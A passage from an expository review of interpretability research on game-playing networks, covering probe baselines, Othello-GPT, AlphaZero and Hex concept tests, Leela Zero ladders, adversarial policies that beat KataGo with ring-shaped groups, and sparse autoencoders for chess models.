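Garg tested this on small transformers that estimate an effect by combining the results of several studies, a task where both reference points can be calculated exactly. On data like the training data, a probe for the studies' combined precision scored 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82, so it recovered $(0.64 - 0.01)/(0.82 - 0.01) = 0.78$ of the gap between floor and ceiling. On noisier data, the score dropped to 0.40, but the floor rose to 0.09 and the ceiling fell to 0.47, so the probe recovered $(0.40 - 0.09)/(0.47 - 0.09)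 = 0.82$ of the gap. Despite the lower score, the network was still extracting about the same share of the information available in the data. If experts' labels are harder to predict from Chess960 positions than from ordinary ones, that could likewise lower a probe's accuracy on Chess960 without any change in how well the network represents the themes.

The highest possible probe score is 1 for a chess concept that a program computes from the position. It must be lower for words in Go commentary, because the board doesn't determine whether a reviewer will mention an atari. Nobody knows how much lower, so it is hard to say whether an AUC of 0.73 for "atari" is poor or close to the best possible.

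### The audit of Othello-GPT

Garg applied the method to the board inside Othello-GPT, using the network Li and colleagues had released and 1,000 new games of random legal moves. The ceiling is again 1, since the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg used three sets of information, each including the one before. The smallest contains only the move number and the square's location. The next adds the square's distance from the latest move, whether any of the last four moves was played there and, if so, by whom. The largest also records whether anyone has played on the square and, if so, who and how long ago. It amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped.

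Garg fitted several kinds of predictor to each set and used the best one's accuracy as the floor. The table shows each floor as the share of squares classified correctly, then the share of the headroom that each probe recovered. Always giving the most common answer would be right 46 per cent of the time.

| Information behind the floor | Floor, black/white/empty | Linear probe (0.74) | Nonlinear probe (0.89) | Floor, mine/theirs/empty | Linear probe (0.99) |
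|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Plus every disc placed, no flips | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Against the smallest set, even the linear probe for colours seems to have found part of the board. But it does worse than the baseline that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network has computed any flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92 per cent of the gap between the same kind of baseline and perfect accuracy. Because that baseline lacks only the effect of flips, this result strongly supports Nanda and colleagues' choice of labels.

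The no-flip floor is 0.80 mainly because it gets every empty square right. It is correct on only 64 per cent of occupied squares, and accuracy on those squares would have been a more informative score.

The nonlinear probe's 45 per cent probably understates what is in the network. Garg fitted each probe on about 4,700 positions, fewer than in the original work, and calls the results lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe classified 98.3 per cent of squares correctly, and their best linear probe 79.6 per cent. If the floor on their data was also about 80 per cent, the nonlinear probe recovered more than 90 per cent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, and the linear probe recovered none of it.

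The result also depends on what information the researcher uses to build the floor. Garg points out that adding rough rules for flips would raise the floor and leave less headroom. The audit can't distinguish a general procedure from the large collection of local rules that some argue Othello-GPT uses. Telling them apart would require building a floor from plausible local rules and checking whether the probe still exceeded it. Garg recommends choosing the information before looking at the probe scores, because a researcher who had seen them could easily pick a floor that gives the desired answer.

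### Probes that are too strong or too sparse

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A weak probe can miss information, while a strong one may do the work itself. Pimentel and colleagues reject this dilemma. They want to know how much information the activations contain, and for that purpose any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T; R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $R$ is the representation, $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing it, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy. A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so they recommend the best one available, with a comparison against simpler information about the input. Their argument is sound, but a researcher who wants to know whether AlphaZero has worked out that a queen is in danger is asking how easy that information is to extract. This calls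 for a simple probe, or for several probes of increasing size, each with its own control. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe passed such a check, because it failed on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

McGrath and colleagues restricted their probes with a penalty on the weights, and they describe how this can go wrong. Imagine a channel that is active on the square of the opponent's queen whenever the player can capture it, and zero everywhere else. The channel represents the concept perfectly, but a probe has to give a separate weight to each of the 64 squares. Suppose that the activation is always 1, that the probe is linear with no constant, and that a capturable queen stands on square $s$ in a share $p_s$ of the training positions. The probe then chooses $w_s$ to minimise

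$$p_s(1 - w_s)^2 + \lambda |w_s|,$$

which gives $w_s = 1 - \lambda/(2p_s)$, or zero if that would be negative. With $\lambda = 0.01$, one of the values McGrath and colleagues tried, a square where $p_s$ is 2 per cent gets a weight of 0.75. A square where it is 0.4 per cent gets no weight at all, so the probe misses every capturable queen there.

In practice, McGrath and colleagues' probes detected capturable queens well, so AlphaZero's activations can't be this awkward for that concept. But they suspect the penalty lowered the scores for pawn concepts, because there are more pawns than other pieces on the board. Varying the penalty would test this, as would summing each channel over the whole board before fitting the probe, since the imaginary queen channel would then need only one weight. They also suggest other kinds of probes, including the one in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum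 Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). This method scores a probe by how short a message could communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that needs many parameters or examples does worse.

A sparse probe is also a poor guide to where a concept is located. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that when several activations are correlated, the sparsity penalty picks among them more or less arbitrarily. McGrath and colleagues found it striking that a small fraction of the activations was enough for accurate predictions, and took this as a sign that channels specialise. But other activations may carry the same information. Refitting the probe without the ones it selected would show whether they do.

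### Correlated concepts

Even the right kind of probe may be detecting something in the network that merely tends to accompany the concept. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two also occur together there. Changing the concept while holding everything else constant could separate them, but chess positions rarely allow this.

McGrath and colleagues use a pinned queen as their example. White might have a king on e1 and a queen on e4, with Black's rook on e8 attacking the queen along the open file. A researcher could make the queen safe from the rook by moving the queen off the file, but White's king would then be in check. The two positions would differ in both "the queen can be captured" and "in check", so a change in activations could reflect either. A pawn on e6 would shield the queen from the rook without exposing the king, but it would also change the number of pawns,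 the pawn structure and the rook's mobility.

A varied set of positions can separate the concept from a particular rival, even though no single edit isolates it. The researcher would score the probe separately on positions where the queen is capturable and moving it would not expose the king, and on positions where the king is in check but the queen is safe. Garg's floor can also separate the two concepts if $O$ consists of the rival. If the activations contained only the rival, no probe could score above that floor. A higher score therefore rules out this explanation, though there may be other correlated concepts that nobody has considered.

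A researcher can also leave the position alone and edit the activations that the probe reads. McGrath and colleagues point out that this tests a different claim, that the network uses the part that seems to encode the concept. The edit may put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its later computations may then make no sense.

### Labels that contain judgements

Some concepts are simple facts about a position, such as whether both players have a rook on the same open file. Stockfish's "threats" score also includes a judgement about how much each threat is worth. When a probe predicts the score badly, AlphaZero may have failed to detect the threats or may weight them differently. McGrath and colleagues lean towards different weighting or a complicated encoding, because specific threats, such as a threat of mate, were easy to decode.

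A difference between AlphaZero's and Stockfish's values for threats would not by itself explain a low probe score. If a layer represented every threat separately in linear form, a linear probe could multiply each one by Stockfish's value and add up the results, regardless of the values AlphaZero gives them. For the score to be low, the network must already have combined the threats using its own values, or represented some of them in a form that the sparse probe can't read. Separate probes for each type of threat would help distinguish these explanations.

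A high probe score for an overall judgement doesn't show that the probe can predict each part of it. Stockfish's total evaluation includes the threats score, yet probes predicted the total more accurately than the threats, with an $r^2$ above 0.75 for the total. Material accounts for much of the total, so a probe can predict it well while getting the threats wrong.

In the 2023 version of their study of AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues found a similar difference between facts and judgements. They looked for directions along which positions with a concept score higher than positions without it. In one late layer, this held in 99 per cent of test comparisons for concepts about which pieces are on the board, but in only 76 per cent for Stockfish's concepts. Stockfish's concepts differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't reflect judgement alone.

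Researchers also have to choose the examples. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much this choice matters for a network that classifies photographs of scenes. They labelled 123 of its neurons using each of two image collections, and 60 neurons received very different labels. One was labelled a pool table detector with the first collection and a horse detector with the second. They also used each collection to find directions in the network for 32 concepts. Both sets of directions detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078.

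The two directions may detect the same thing even if their similarity is low, because very different weights can give nearly the same predictions when activations are correlated. Testing each direction on the other collection would settle whether they do. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using examples that resemble the network's training data. For AlphaZero, this would mean fitting a second set of probes to positions from its own games.

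### No line between present and absent

McGrath and colleagues know of no threshold for $r^2$ between 0 and 1 above which a concept counts as present. In Garg's analysis of a network trained on gene activity, a probe scored 0.81 on one data set and 0.57 on another. The floors for those data sets were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probe recovered almost the same share of the headroom on each, 57 and 52 per cent.

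Even a very high score per square can overstate how well a probe recovers the whole board. The best linear probe of Othello-GPT was right about 99.6 per cent of squares. If its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right on only $0.996^{64} \approx 77$ per cent of boards, and one wrong disc can change which moves are legal. Errors probably cluster, so the real share is likely to be higher.

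A probe can get a middling score when the network computes a concept fully for some positions and not at all for others, and in that case it makes little sense to call the concept half present. Because AlphaZero's filters are small, its early blocks may detect that a knight can take a nearby queen before later blocks detect that a bishop can take one across the board. McGrath and colleagues recommend looking for patterns in the probe's successes and failures and using them to refine the concept. In this example, separate probes for short and long captures would be more informative than any threshold for deciding whether the concept is present.

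Researchers give more weight to changes in a probe's score than to its absolute value. A sharp rise during training must come from the network, because the positions and the fitting procedure stay the same. Low scores need more caution. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result as weak evidence of absence. In Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes did poorly when trained to label discs as black or white, but well when trained to label them as the current player's or the opponent's.

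### Information that the network does not use

A concept can pass all of these checks and still have no influence on the next move. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes of language models can be highly accurate for properties the model does not need for its task, as *Before the Choice* (2026) recounts. A game network may also hold information it does not need, or information that an earlier layer needed and no later layer removed. Sandmann and colleagues report chess puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though its activations contain information about the correct continuation.

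Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, examined this problem in 24 transformers trained on lists of chess moves. They fitted a linear probe to each network's last layer to read out the board, then tried to make the network play an illegal move. The attacker played White and made only legal moves, while the network answered with its most probable move. In one attack, White chose the moves that caused the largest errors in the board read out by the probe. This attack should have been effective if the network used that board to choose its moves.

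Against a network trained on 10 million random games, an attack based on the probe produced an illegal move in 54 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent when the opponent moved at random. An attack that directly targeted positions where an illegal reply was likely succeeded in 97 per cent. For the networks trained on the largest data sets, at most 19 per cent of the illegal moves in the probe attack would have been legal on the board decoded by the probe. The rest were illegal on that board too, but the networks still played them.

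Balogh and Jelasity also compared the change in the last layer's activations that would improve the prediction of the next move with the change that would improve the probe's output. In every network, the directions of the two changes were almost at right angles. They conclude that the board extracted by the probe has no causal role in most of these networks.

That conclusion is convincing for the last layer but may not apply to earlier ones. By the last layer, a network may have finished using its representation of the board to choose a move, and the probe could be detecting a leftover. Karvonen edited the board representation in the residual stream of a network trained on one of the same collections of human games, and the edits changed its moves. The two results are compatible if networks of this kind use the representation in their middle layers and then keep a copy that has no further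 effect.

Determining whether a network uses a concept that a probe can decode requires interventions at several depths, with a control for damage, because removing almost any activations can change the network's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a suitable comparison for language models. The study identified the features a probe relied on most and those to which the model's output was most sensitive. Removing features in both groups changed the output far more often than removing the same number of random features or of features that mattered only to the probe.

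## Behavioural tests of concepts in Hex and Go

In a behavioural test, the researcher builds positions that a player can win only by acting on a concept, lets the network play them, and counts how often it finds the right moves. Unlike probing, this does not involve examining the network's activations. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) borrowed this kind of test from research on language models and applied both it and probes to an AlphaZero-style program for Hex.

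In Hex, two players take turns placing a stone on an empty cell of a hexagonal grid. Black wins by joining the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and White wins by joining the left and right edges. Stones never move or leave the board, and exactly one player ends up with such a chain, so there are no draws.

The network had eight layers of 512 units and played on a 9×9 Hex board, searching 64 nodes per move. Playing Black, the side that wins with perfect play, it won 92 per cent of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. Lovering and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from its training.

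### Nine concepts

A chain of touching stones is easy to block, so Hex players rely on patterns that guarantee a connection before the stones touch. The simplest is the bridge. Suppose Black has stones on d4 and c6, and the two cells that touch both stones, c5 and d5, are empty. If White plays in one of these cells, Black can connect the stones by playing in the other, so the connection is safe as long as Black answers.

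Three other concepts, the crescent, the trapezoid and the span, are larger patterns of this kind. A fifth guarantees a connection from a single stone to the edge of the board. Two more concern ladders, which in Hex are sequences of forced moves. In a bottleneck, the defender blocks the attacker for the whole length of the ladder. In a ladder escape, the attacker already has a stone further along the path and breaks through when the ladder reaches it.

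The last two concepts are about where not to play. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player, who can make any stone the opponent plays there useless with the right reply.

The same pattern can decide the game now or matter only later. Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term when using it is enough to win, typically because the pattern is already connected to the player's edges, and long-term when using it is not enough.

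### What the Hex probes found

For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards. They placed the pattern at different positions on an empty board and added random opposing stones. The boards without the concept had the same mix of stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered. For the short-term version, they connected the pattern to the edges. They then fitted a linear probe at every layer.

The control for selectivity was a set of scrambled boards, with the contents of the cells rearranged in the same random way on every board. A linear probe on the raw input should do equally well on real and scrambled boards, because the same weights can be reordered to match. Any gap at a later layer must therefore come from the network. But the gap doesn't have to come from a representation of the bridge itself. The network might process real boards better simply because it has learned which cells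 are neighbours.

Selectivity was high for most short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones. It was low for the two ladder concepts, which the probes could easily detect even on scrambled boards. The team suggests this is because ladders lie along the edges and have fewer possible arrangements.

Probes for short-term concepts worked best in the last layers, and probes for long-term concepts in the middle ones. The same was true in smaller networks with two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest two reasons but did not test them. Short-term concepts may need information from the whole board and therefore more layers, or they may be represented near the output because they directly affect the next move. A short-term pattern also means that one player is about to win, so the late probes may partly be detecting the expected result, which the value head needs.

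### One hundred positions per concept

The team built 100 positions per concept for the behavioural tests. In a test based on the bridge above, Black's stones would run from the top edge to d4 and from c6 to the bottom edge, and White's from the left edge to b5 and from e5 to the right edge. White then plays d5. Black can win at once with c5, but after any other move White takes c5 and wins.

The test positions must leave no room for delay because AlphaZero's training rewards winning regardless of how many moves it takes. In one position with three bridges that guaranteed a win, the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Pass rates dropped when the team left White's chain unfinished, so that Black could wait without losing. A test that didn't account for these delays would have counted them as ignorance of the concept.

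By the end of training, the program could use all seven connecting and ladder concepts to win. The team couldn't test dead and captured cells this way, because playing there never changes the result. They instead let the program continue the game against itself and checked whether it filled such a cell. At the end of training, it still did so in 25 per cent of tests, but this may only be because it had no reason to avoid a wasted move. Probes also detected these two concepts less well than most of the others, which would make sense if the network had little use for them.

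### Search before the network

Performance on the tests began to improve about halfway through training. The full program with search started to pass before the policy head did by itself. Lovering and colleagues defined the first improvement as the first checkpoint that was 5 per cent above the baseline, and this came earlier for the behavioural tests than for probe accuracy. Both levelled off near the end of training. The team concludes that search discovers the concepts and that the network absorbs them as it learns to imitate the search. The order could have been different, with the value head learning a concept first and guiding the search towards it.

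The early passes may not involve a concept. In the bridge position, a search that follows the rules can find c5 by trying moves and ruling out the others, which lose on the next turn. The policy head does not search, so its later passes are better evidence that the network had learned something about the pattern. The comparison with the probes is also rough, because a 5 per cent improvement in a pass rate is not equivalent to a 5 per cent improvement in a probe's accuracy.

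The network also had to learn the layout of the board, since it received the cells as a flat list. The team compared the first-layer weights for different cells and found that neighbouring cells gradually acquired similar weights. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, each cell's most similar cells were nearly always its true neighbours. This change also began around the middle of training, so the network did not learn the layout first and the patterns afterwards.

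Lovering and colleagues say they did not test for a causal link and did not show, for example, that the program blunders on boards where a probe fails to detect the pattern. They also point out that all the positive tests amount to stopping an opponent who is about to connect. In the bridge position, c5 completes Black's bridge and is also the last gap in White's chain, so a network that had only learned to fill such gaps would pass. They reply that pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, and that the program still had to use each pattern to block. Better positions could only partly solve this, because in Hex a player connects exactly when the opponent can't. Starting the test several moves earlier, before there is an obvious gap to fill, would at least make the shortcut less useful.

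Passing a behavioural test therefore shows that the program can find the right moves in positions like those tested, but not how it finds them. A program may fail because it lacks the concept, because it has no reason to use it, or because it computes the right move but plays another, as Leela sometimes does in chess. Forced positions rule out only the second explanation.

### Ladders in Go

A ladder in Go normally ends at the edge of the board, where the chased stones die. But one defending stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, can save them. Beginners learn to look along the diagonal for such a stone before starting a ladder. ELF OpenGo was a strong player but often mishandled ladders. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) gives this as one reason to want proofs of correct play.

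Many Go programs work out ladders outside the network. KataGo, the strongest open-source one, receives information about ladders in its input, so good ladder play is poor evidence of what its network has learned. Haoxing Du therefore studied Leela Zero in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023). Leela Zero is an open recreation of AlphaGo Zero that receives only the stones and whose turn it is. Its network has 40 residual blocks with 256 channels each, and Du studied it without the search.

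The test used 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for one stone, a ladder breaker. The policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7 per cent without the breaker and 3.4 per cent with it. Because nothing else differed within each pair, the breaker must have caused the drop.

Du then used activation patching to find where the network registers that stone, copying activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one. If $p$ is the probability of the ladder move, the effect of a patch is

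$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}.$$

Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9 per cent, corresponding to a fall in probability from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 per cent. The patch changes only 5×19×19 = 1,805 numbers. It also works about as early as possible. Each block has two 3×3 convolutions, so information travels at most two points per block, and in Du's example the breaker cannot affect the ladder move in fewer than four blocks.

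Channel 118 apparently responds to the possible ladder breaker, but it does not detect the ladder itself. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely, while the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. So other parts of the network must determine whether there is a ladder to break. A probe fitted only on Du's pairs could have missed the distinction between breaker and ladder, because every board in those pairs contains a ladder.

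The network's ability is also less consistent than a player's understanding of ladders. Channel 118 handles ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left, and similar channels seem to handle the other directions. Du used only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. Long ladders are rare in the training games because players seldom play them out. Du found 154 combinations of block and channel that contribute to channel 118, but together they accounted for only about 40 per cent of its effect, so how the channel forms is largely unexplained.

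### Groups that form a ring

Go programs have a more serious gap in a concept every player needs, the life and death of groups. A group of stones dies when the opponent fills all its liberties, the empty points next to it. If the group surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, the opponent can't fill both, so the group is alive.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The resulting adversary loses to amateurs. Against KataGo, it steers the game until KataGo has built a large group that closes into a ring, then captures the ring. These are its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

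| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Yet even a very large search often failed in the Go tests, whereas in the Hex tests search could make up for an untrained network because the game was nearly over.

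The Hex program filled dead cells when it was already winning, but KataGo misjudged which groups were alive. For most of a typical game it estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage over humans. When the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, he had a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had thought even one win would be a success. The matches involved different versions of KataGo, but the difference in results is so large that Pelrine's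 wins must come from a specific weakness in how the program evaluates positions.

Other Go programs share this gap. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained against neither and predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. These rates are low, but much higher than would be expected of a player that amateurs can beat.

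### Why a ring might look alive

KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Since each convolution reaches only neighbouring points, the network could count the liberties of a long group by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a group with branches, but in a ring the total can return to its starting point and go round again, so a ring with five liberties might appear to have ten. To prevent this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted.

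Wu supports the idea with edited positions. When the ring is broken, KataGo judges the position correctly, even if the stones inside are still surrounded and the group has the same kinds of liberties. Wu also estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so the simple method would work in almost all of them. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that the explanation was broadly right.

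In a later comment on Du's analysis, Wu suggested that the network makes the same mistake with eyes. This would better explain KataGo's confidence, because a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, while a group with many liberties can still be in trouble. If the network counts one eye twice, it should evaluate the group as safe.

Nobody has traced this double counting inside a network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by one stone, which either closed the ring or left it open. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. The same channels changed when KataGo trained on ring positions. They seem to be involved in the error, but this comparison doesn't show what they compute.

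### Attempts at repair

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included games that start from ring positions, at first 0.08 per cent of all games and later a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the problem itself had gone, by training new adversaries against this KataGo and against two other attempts at a repair:

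| Attempted repair | New adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in KataGo's training (network from May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

All three adversaries won with rings. After the nine rounds, the defended network rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against, but it lost to new ones that used a ring of a different size or with different stones inside. These differences are minor to a human player, who would find each ring about equally easy to defend against. The networks seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

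The transformer is a test of part of Wu's explanation, because with attention heads it doesn't need to pass a count from stone to stone. It was strong enough to win two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, links the loss to a complicated corner pattern that other Go programs also handle badly. The transformer misjudged rings too, so small filters can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. The other half of Wu's explanation, that large rings are too rare in the training games, fits this result well.

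Tseng and colleagues' tests support the claim that these programs misjudge whether a group with a cyclic shape will live, but not their broader claim that the programs "fail to represent" such shapes. The channels that Wang and colleagues found respond to the stone that closes the ring, so some information about the shape may be present.

KataGo evidently has something close to the human concept of a living group, because it could not play so well otherwise. Its concept differs from the human one on shapes that hardly ever occur. A linear probe for living groups, fitted and tested on ordinary games, could score almost perfectly without revealing this difference. The adversary found it because its training rewarded it for reaching positions where KataGo was wrong.

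According to KataGo's training site, the project released its first official transformer models in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in August, and its strongest network is now a transformer. Greater strength doesn't guarantee that the problem with rings is gone, and Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that the new architecture will solve it. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from that August, quotes the champion Ke Jie as saying that people can still beat the best programs through a known bug, even after giving them nine stones. He named no version and described the method only as deliberately chaotic play, so his remark is no substitute for testing the new networks against an adversary trained to beat them.

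## Matching single units and sparse features to concepts

Probes and behavioural tests start from a concept that a person has chosen. Researchers can also start from the network. They first have to decide how to divide it into parts, and then they look for what each part responds to. This may reveal concepts that nobody thought to test for, and it can also show how much of the network has no human label.

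### Why single units are hard to label

Single units are the obvious parts of a network to try to match to concepts. A researcher can collect the positions where a unit is most active and look for something they share. Often the positions fall into unrelated groups, for example some with pinned knights and others with pawns about to promote. Such a unit is called polysemantic.

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, describes it as the phenomenon that has kept researchers from interpreting neurons directly. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit in a third if the directions are allowed to overlap. Here is an invented example:

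| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight fork | 1 | 0 |
| Threat of mate on the back rank | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pawn about to promote | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect one of these concepts by multiplying the activations by that concept's row, adding up the results and setting negative totals to zero. If only one concept is present, it gets a score of 1 and the others get 0. If a fork and a back-rank threat occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts score only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

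In this layer, both units respond to several concepts, and the two concepts other than forks are spread across both units. Someone examining the units one at a time would find no clear match between units and concepts, although the layer keeps the three concepts separate enough for later layers to use them.

### Factors and covariances in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues tried two ways of examining AlphaZero's activations without choosing concepts in advance. The first was non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for a small set of patterns that add up to the activations. They treated each square of a position as a row of 256 activations, one per channel, and stacked the rows from 10,000 positions into a large matrix $\hat{\mathbf{Z}}$. Then they solved

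$$\min_{\mathbf{F},\,\boldsymbol{\Omega}\,\ge\,0}\;\|\hat{\mathbf{Z}} - \boldsymbol{\Omega}\mathbf{F}\|_2^2.$$

$\mathbf{F}$ contains 36 factors, each a pattern across the 256 channels, and $\boldsymbol{\Omega}$ records how strongly each factor is present on each square. Neither may contain negative numbers, so factors can only add to one another. The researchers drew each factor's strengths on the board and looked for a meaning. They had 720 factors to explain, 36 from each of 20 blocks.

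The clearest factors concern moves. One factor in the first block marks squares that the player's pieces can reach diagonally, but only towards the upper right and up to three squares away. The full set of diagonal moves takes several blocks to develop, as one would expect from small filters. A factor in the third block shows how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which is probably useful for working out exchanges. Another factor seems to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

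Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have used the wrong number of factors, that activations on a square may no longer represent that square, or that some factors may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier blocks. Superposition makes the first explanation more likely, because 36 factors can't separate all the concepts if 256 channels hold more than 256 of them.

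The second method was to measure which pieces on which squares tend to accompany a high activation. Let $a_n$ be a unit's activation in position $n$, and let $x_n$ be 1 if a given piece stands on a given square there and 0 if not. Their covariance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(a_n - \bar{a})(x_n - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{x}$ are averages over all $N$ positions, in this case 1.4 million from grandmaster games. For units aligned with e4 in the first block, the method found detectors for local arrangements of pieces, and a few for long-range pieces that could move along a diagonal or a straight line.

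It also produced an error for one unit, which appeared to respond to pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them, but also to rooks on a1 and a8. A 3×3 filter centred on e4 can't detect anything on a1. The rooks appeared because that arrangement occurs mostly in the opening, when the rooks are usually still in their corners. The filter's size reveals the mistake here, but this check wouldn't work in later blocks, where information from the whole board can reach every unit.

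A label that fits a unit in one block also may not fit it in another. One unit detects opposing central pawns in the first block and keeps much the same pattern through all 20 blocks. But another starts out detecting an opposing light-squared bishop, and its pattern changes as information from elsewhere on the board reaches it.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Matrix factorisation described 256 channels with 36 factors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes the other way and describes a layer with far more features than it has units, while allowing only a few to be active at once. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the simplest form. For activations $\mathbf{h}$, the SAE computes

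$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_d\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d,$$

and training adjusts its weights to minimise

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing $\mathbf{h}$. The second penalizes every active feature, which pushes the SAE to describe each position with few of them. If the network stores its concepts in superposition, and few occur at once, the features may match those concepts.

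A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it imitates a layer instead of copying its activations. It takes the input $\mathbf{x}$ of an MLP, the small network that processes each square or token separately in a transformer layer, and tries to produce the MLP's output:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{Top-}K(W_E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_D.$$

This version replaces the sparsity penalty with Top-$K$, which keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. An SAE feature describes something present in the activations, whereas a transcoder feature detects a pattern in the input and adds something to the output, so it describes a step of the computation.

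Nothing in these objectives refers to chess, so a feature that matches a chess concept is evidence about the network. But the features also depend on the penalty and the training positions. If two facts usually occur together in those positions, one feature for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than one for each fact, even if the network represents the facts separately.

### Grading a dictionary against the board

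For a board game, researchers can list facts that a good SAE should find, starting with the contents of each square. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used such lists to define two scores for SAEs. Both rely on precision (P), the share of a feature's activations that fit the label, and recall (R), the share of cases fitting the label in which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

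Their first score, coverage, takes each fact $g$ from a set $G$, such as "white knight on f3", and finds the single feature that detects it best:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g),$$

where $i$ is a feature and $t$ is the activation above which it counts as active. The second, board reconstruction, links each feature to the facts that it predicts with high precision. It then puts together a board from all the features active in a position and compares this with the real one.

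Coverage and reconstruction scores can disagree. Suppose five features each respond to a different fifth of the positions with a white knight on f3 and to nothing else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so the best F1 is 0.33. But one of the five is active whenever the knight is there, so the reconstruction always includes the knight. Coverage is higher when a single feature matches each fact, while reconstruction only requires that the features together identify the facts. Guessing can also produce a good reconstruction, as it did in the first layer of the chess model, where most of the score came from pieces on their starting squares.

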